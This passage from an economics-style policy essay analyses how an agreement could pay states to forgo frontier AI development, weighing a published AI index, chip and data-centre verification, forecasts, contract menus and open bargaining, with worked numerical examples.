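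Private information can block a deal even when both sides are right on average. Suppose half of the states a payer might approach have a 1% chance of reaching the frontier and half have a 9% chance, and only the state knows which kind it is. Success is worth $100 billion to the state and would do $160 billion of damage to the payer. The payer must offer at least $9 billion to win over the strong states, but an average state's restraint is worth only 5% × $160 billion = $8 billion to the payer. It will therefore offer a little over $1 billion, and only the weak states will accept. Yet a strong state's restraint is worth $14.4 billion to the payer, so both would gain from a deal at $12 billion. Muthoo describes the same problem with houses. A buyer who can't tell a good house from a bad one may not offer enough for the good one, and the seller of a bad house has an incentive to call it good.

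The payer doesn't know what the state knows about its own laboratories. An index built from public data does little to solve this, because the payer can already see those data.

Publishing an official estimate could also change what governments do. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability at the expense of safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. A government whose odds were put at 0.05% might drop its programme without being paid to, while an estimate of 9% might alarm its rivals and encourage it to continue.

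Publishing the index annually may also delay a deal. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2011) reviews models in which both parties overrate their positions. Lasting optimism doesn't cause long delays by itself because, as Yildiz explains elsewhere, it leaves so little room for a deal that neither party can expect much from waiting. But optimists who expect to learn during the talks may wait to persuade each other. If India expects next year's index to show 9% and the payer expects it to show 0.05%, both have a reason to postpone signing until it appears.

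### Five uses for a score

How much an index's errors matter depends on what the agreement uses the score for. France's score for 2023 fell from 27.88 to 22.54 between the two versions that Stanford published in 2024. The table shows what this revision would have done under five invented rules.

| Use of the score | Rule | Effect on France | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | $200 million for each point | Loses $1.07 billion | Every revision changes every payment |
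| Broad bands | $1 billion for 15 to 25 points, $5 billion above 25 | Loses $4 billion | Crossing an edge is worth a fortune |
| Minimum for eligibility | No payment below 10 points | None | Poor data can exclude a real contender |
| Trigger for review | Talks reopen after a change of five points | A needless review | Misses changes that all countries share |
| Background information | No fixed effect | None | Each side cites the index that suits it |

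All eight countries whose scores Stanford gives in both versions would have received a different amount under the multiplier. Under the bands, six would have received the same amount, but France and the United Arab Emirates would each have lost $4 billion. Bands therefore leave most countries unaffected but produce much larger errors for a few.

Bands also concentrate the incentive to cheat among countries near a threshold. Suppose scores vary randomly between editions, with a standard deviation of two points. A country expecting 24.5 points has about a 40% chance of finishing above 25. Adding half a point raises that chance to 50%, an increase worth about $400 million. Under the multiplier, the same half point is worth $100 million to every country. Under the bands, it is worth less than $30 million to a country expecting 20 points, so countries in the middle of a band have little reason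 to seek it. But some cheap improvements are much larger than half a point. A national AI strategy is worth 4.4 points under Stanford's 2024 weights, enough to move a country without one from 21 points into the top band.

One remedy is to move a country to another band only if its score passes the edge by a set margin. A three-point margin would have kept both France and the Emirates in the top band. But a newcomer with 22.5 points would get $1 billion while France got $5 billion for the same score, and the newcomer would probably find that hard to accept.

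The indices are best suited to setting a minimum score for eligibility, because the minimum only has to exclude states with no realistic chance of reaching the frontier. A state below the minimum could still receive something for joining. The rule should not apply to countries with very incomplete data, such as Russia.

A trigger for review looks safer, because a false alarm would waste only some negotiating time. But it could easily fail to go off when a review is most needed. In Gan's model, both countries pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that secretly resumed development could catch up with the paused leader in 12 months at the start of the pause, in 8.6 months after a year and in 5.7 months after two, although neither country's AI has improved. In Gan's main example, the countries can no longer sustain the agreement after 18.9 months without cheaper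 monitoring or other changes. Min-max scaling would completely hide the growth in chips on a computing indicator, because every country's score stays the same if every country's computing power doubles. Total computing power would be a better trigger.

An index used as background information can do little harm and may help negotiators notice a state they had overlooked. This use and setting the minimum for eligibility seem the most defensible, and neither involves setting a price.

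### Substitutes for an index

A few indicators that inspectors can check would avoid much of the noise in a composite index. Large AI data centres are the obvious candidate. The verified pause in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* relies on them, with each side declaring its computing power and inspectors counting chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the plan's estimate that about 99% of computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare, and says a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The remaining 1% may still matter, because if the world had 20 million advanced AI chips, it would amount to 200,000, enough for two clusters of the size a large training run needs.

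The main weakness is that governments would have to trust a verification system that does not exist yet. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that they would need to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and believe that nobody would use inspections for spying. By the project's own assessment, work on several core parts has not started or is behind schedule, yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to near-total accounting in about three years. Paying states by the data centre would also reward them for building more.

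Forecasts estimate the odds directly. Experts can take account of chip supplies, budgets and intentions, which an index handles badly, and a prediction market would give people a financial reason to be right. No proposal for an AI agreement appears to set payments this way. But the forecast must concern what a state would do if it did not sign. A market can handle this by cancelling all bets if the state signs, but then manipulation costs almost nothing. If each percentage point adds $1 billion to the payment, a government could bet $100 million on its own success, push its odds from 5% to 6%, sign the agreement and get the $100 million back. Expert panels avoid this problem, but too few states have reached the frontier to show which experts are well calibrated, and each government would want its own experts on the panel.

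Instead of estimating each state's odds, a payer could offer several contracts and learn the odds from which one the state chooses. The payer in the earlier example, which could not tell weak states with odds of 1% from strong states with odds of 9%, could offer either $9.5 billion in cash or $1 billion in cash plus access to the leading models. Suppose access is worth $9 billion to a weak state, which can build nothing similar, and $1 billion to a strong one, which already has fairly good models. The weak state prefers the package with access, worth $10 billion to it, and the strong state prefers the cash. Both types now sign. The payer gains from the strong states, whose restraint is worth $14.4 billion to it, and also from the weak ones if access costs less than $600 million to provide.

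This only works if the payer has correctly guessed how much each kind of state values access, and the more obvious menu fails badly. Suppose the payer offers $6 billion for full restraint and $5 billion for a partial promise that gives up half of a state's chance. Full restraint would cost a weak state $1 billion and the partial promise would cost it $0.5 billion, so it chooses full restraint. Those promises would cost a strong state $9 billion and $4.5 billion, so it chooses the partial one. The payer gets the strictest promises from the states it worries about least. A strong state might also avoid a contract that revealed its strength, since the payer could use that knowledge at renewal. No AI proposal appears to include such a menu, although Dennis and colleagues consider its possible parts. They think sharing access could be relatively practical if providers guard against misuse, whereas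 sharing computing resources could spread dangerous capabilities.

The last possibility is open bargaining, in which the parties agree on a price without any formula. *AI 2040* comes close to this by letting a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", decide which training practices are unsafe. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the plan has detailed rules for making computing power visible but almost none for settling disputes between governments. It argues that states sign agreements partly to reduce what they will have to fight over later. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the present situation and invited better proposals. The same author expects the side that is falling behind to want a deal more, which would weaken its position in open bargaining.

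Open bargaining can take account of what a formula leaves out, including fear, alternatives and the behaviour of allies. Its main weakness is that it may take too long or fail. Muthoo describes how governments strengthen their position by making public promises that would be damaging to break, and how talks can stall when two such promises conflict. A published index could make this worse by giving each government a number to promise its voters. Delay is also one of the few ways for a state to prove its strength, since a state with a good alternative can hold out longer than one that is bluffing. Such a delay means a strike in a wage dispute, and would mean more months of racing in talks about frontier AI.
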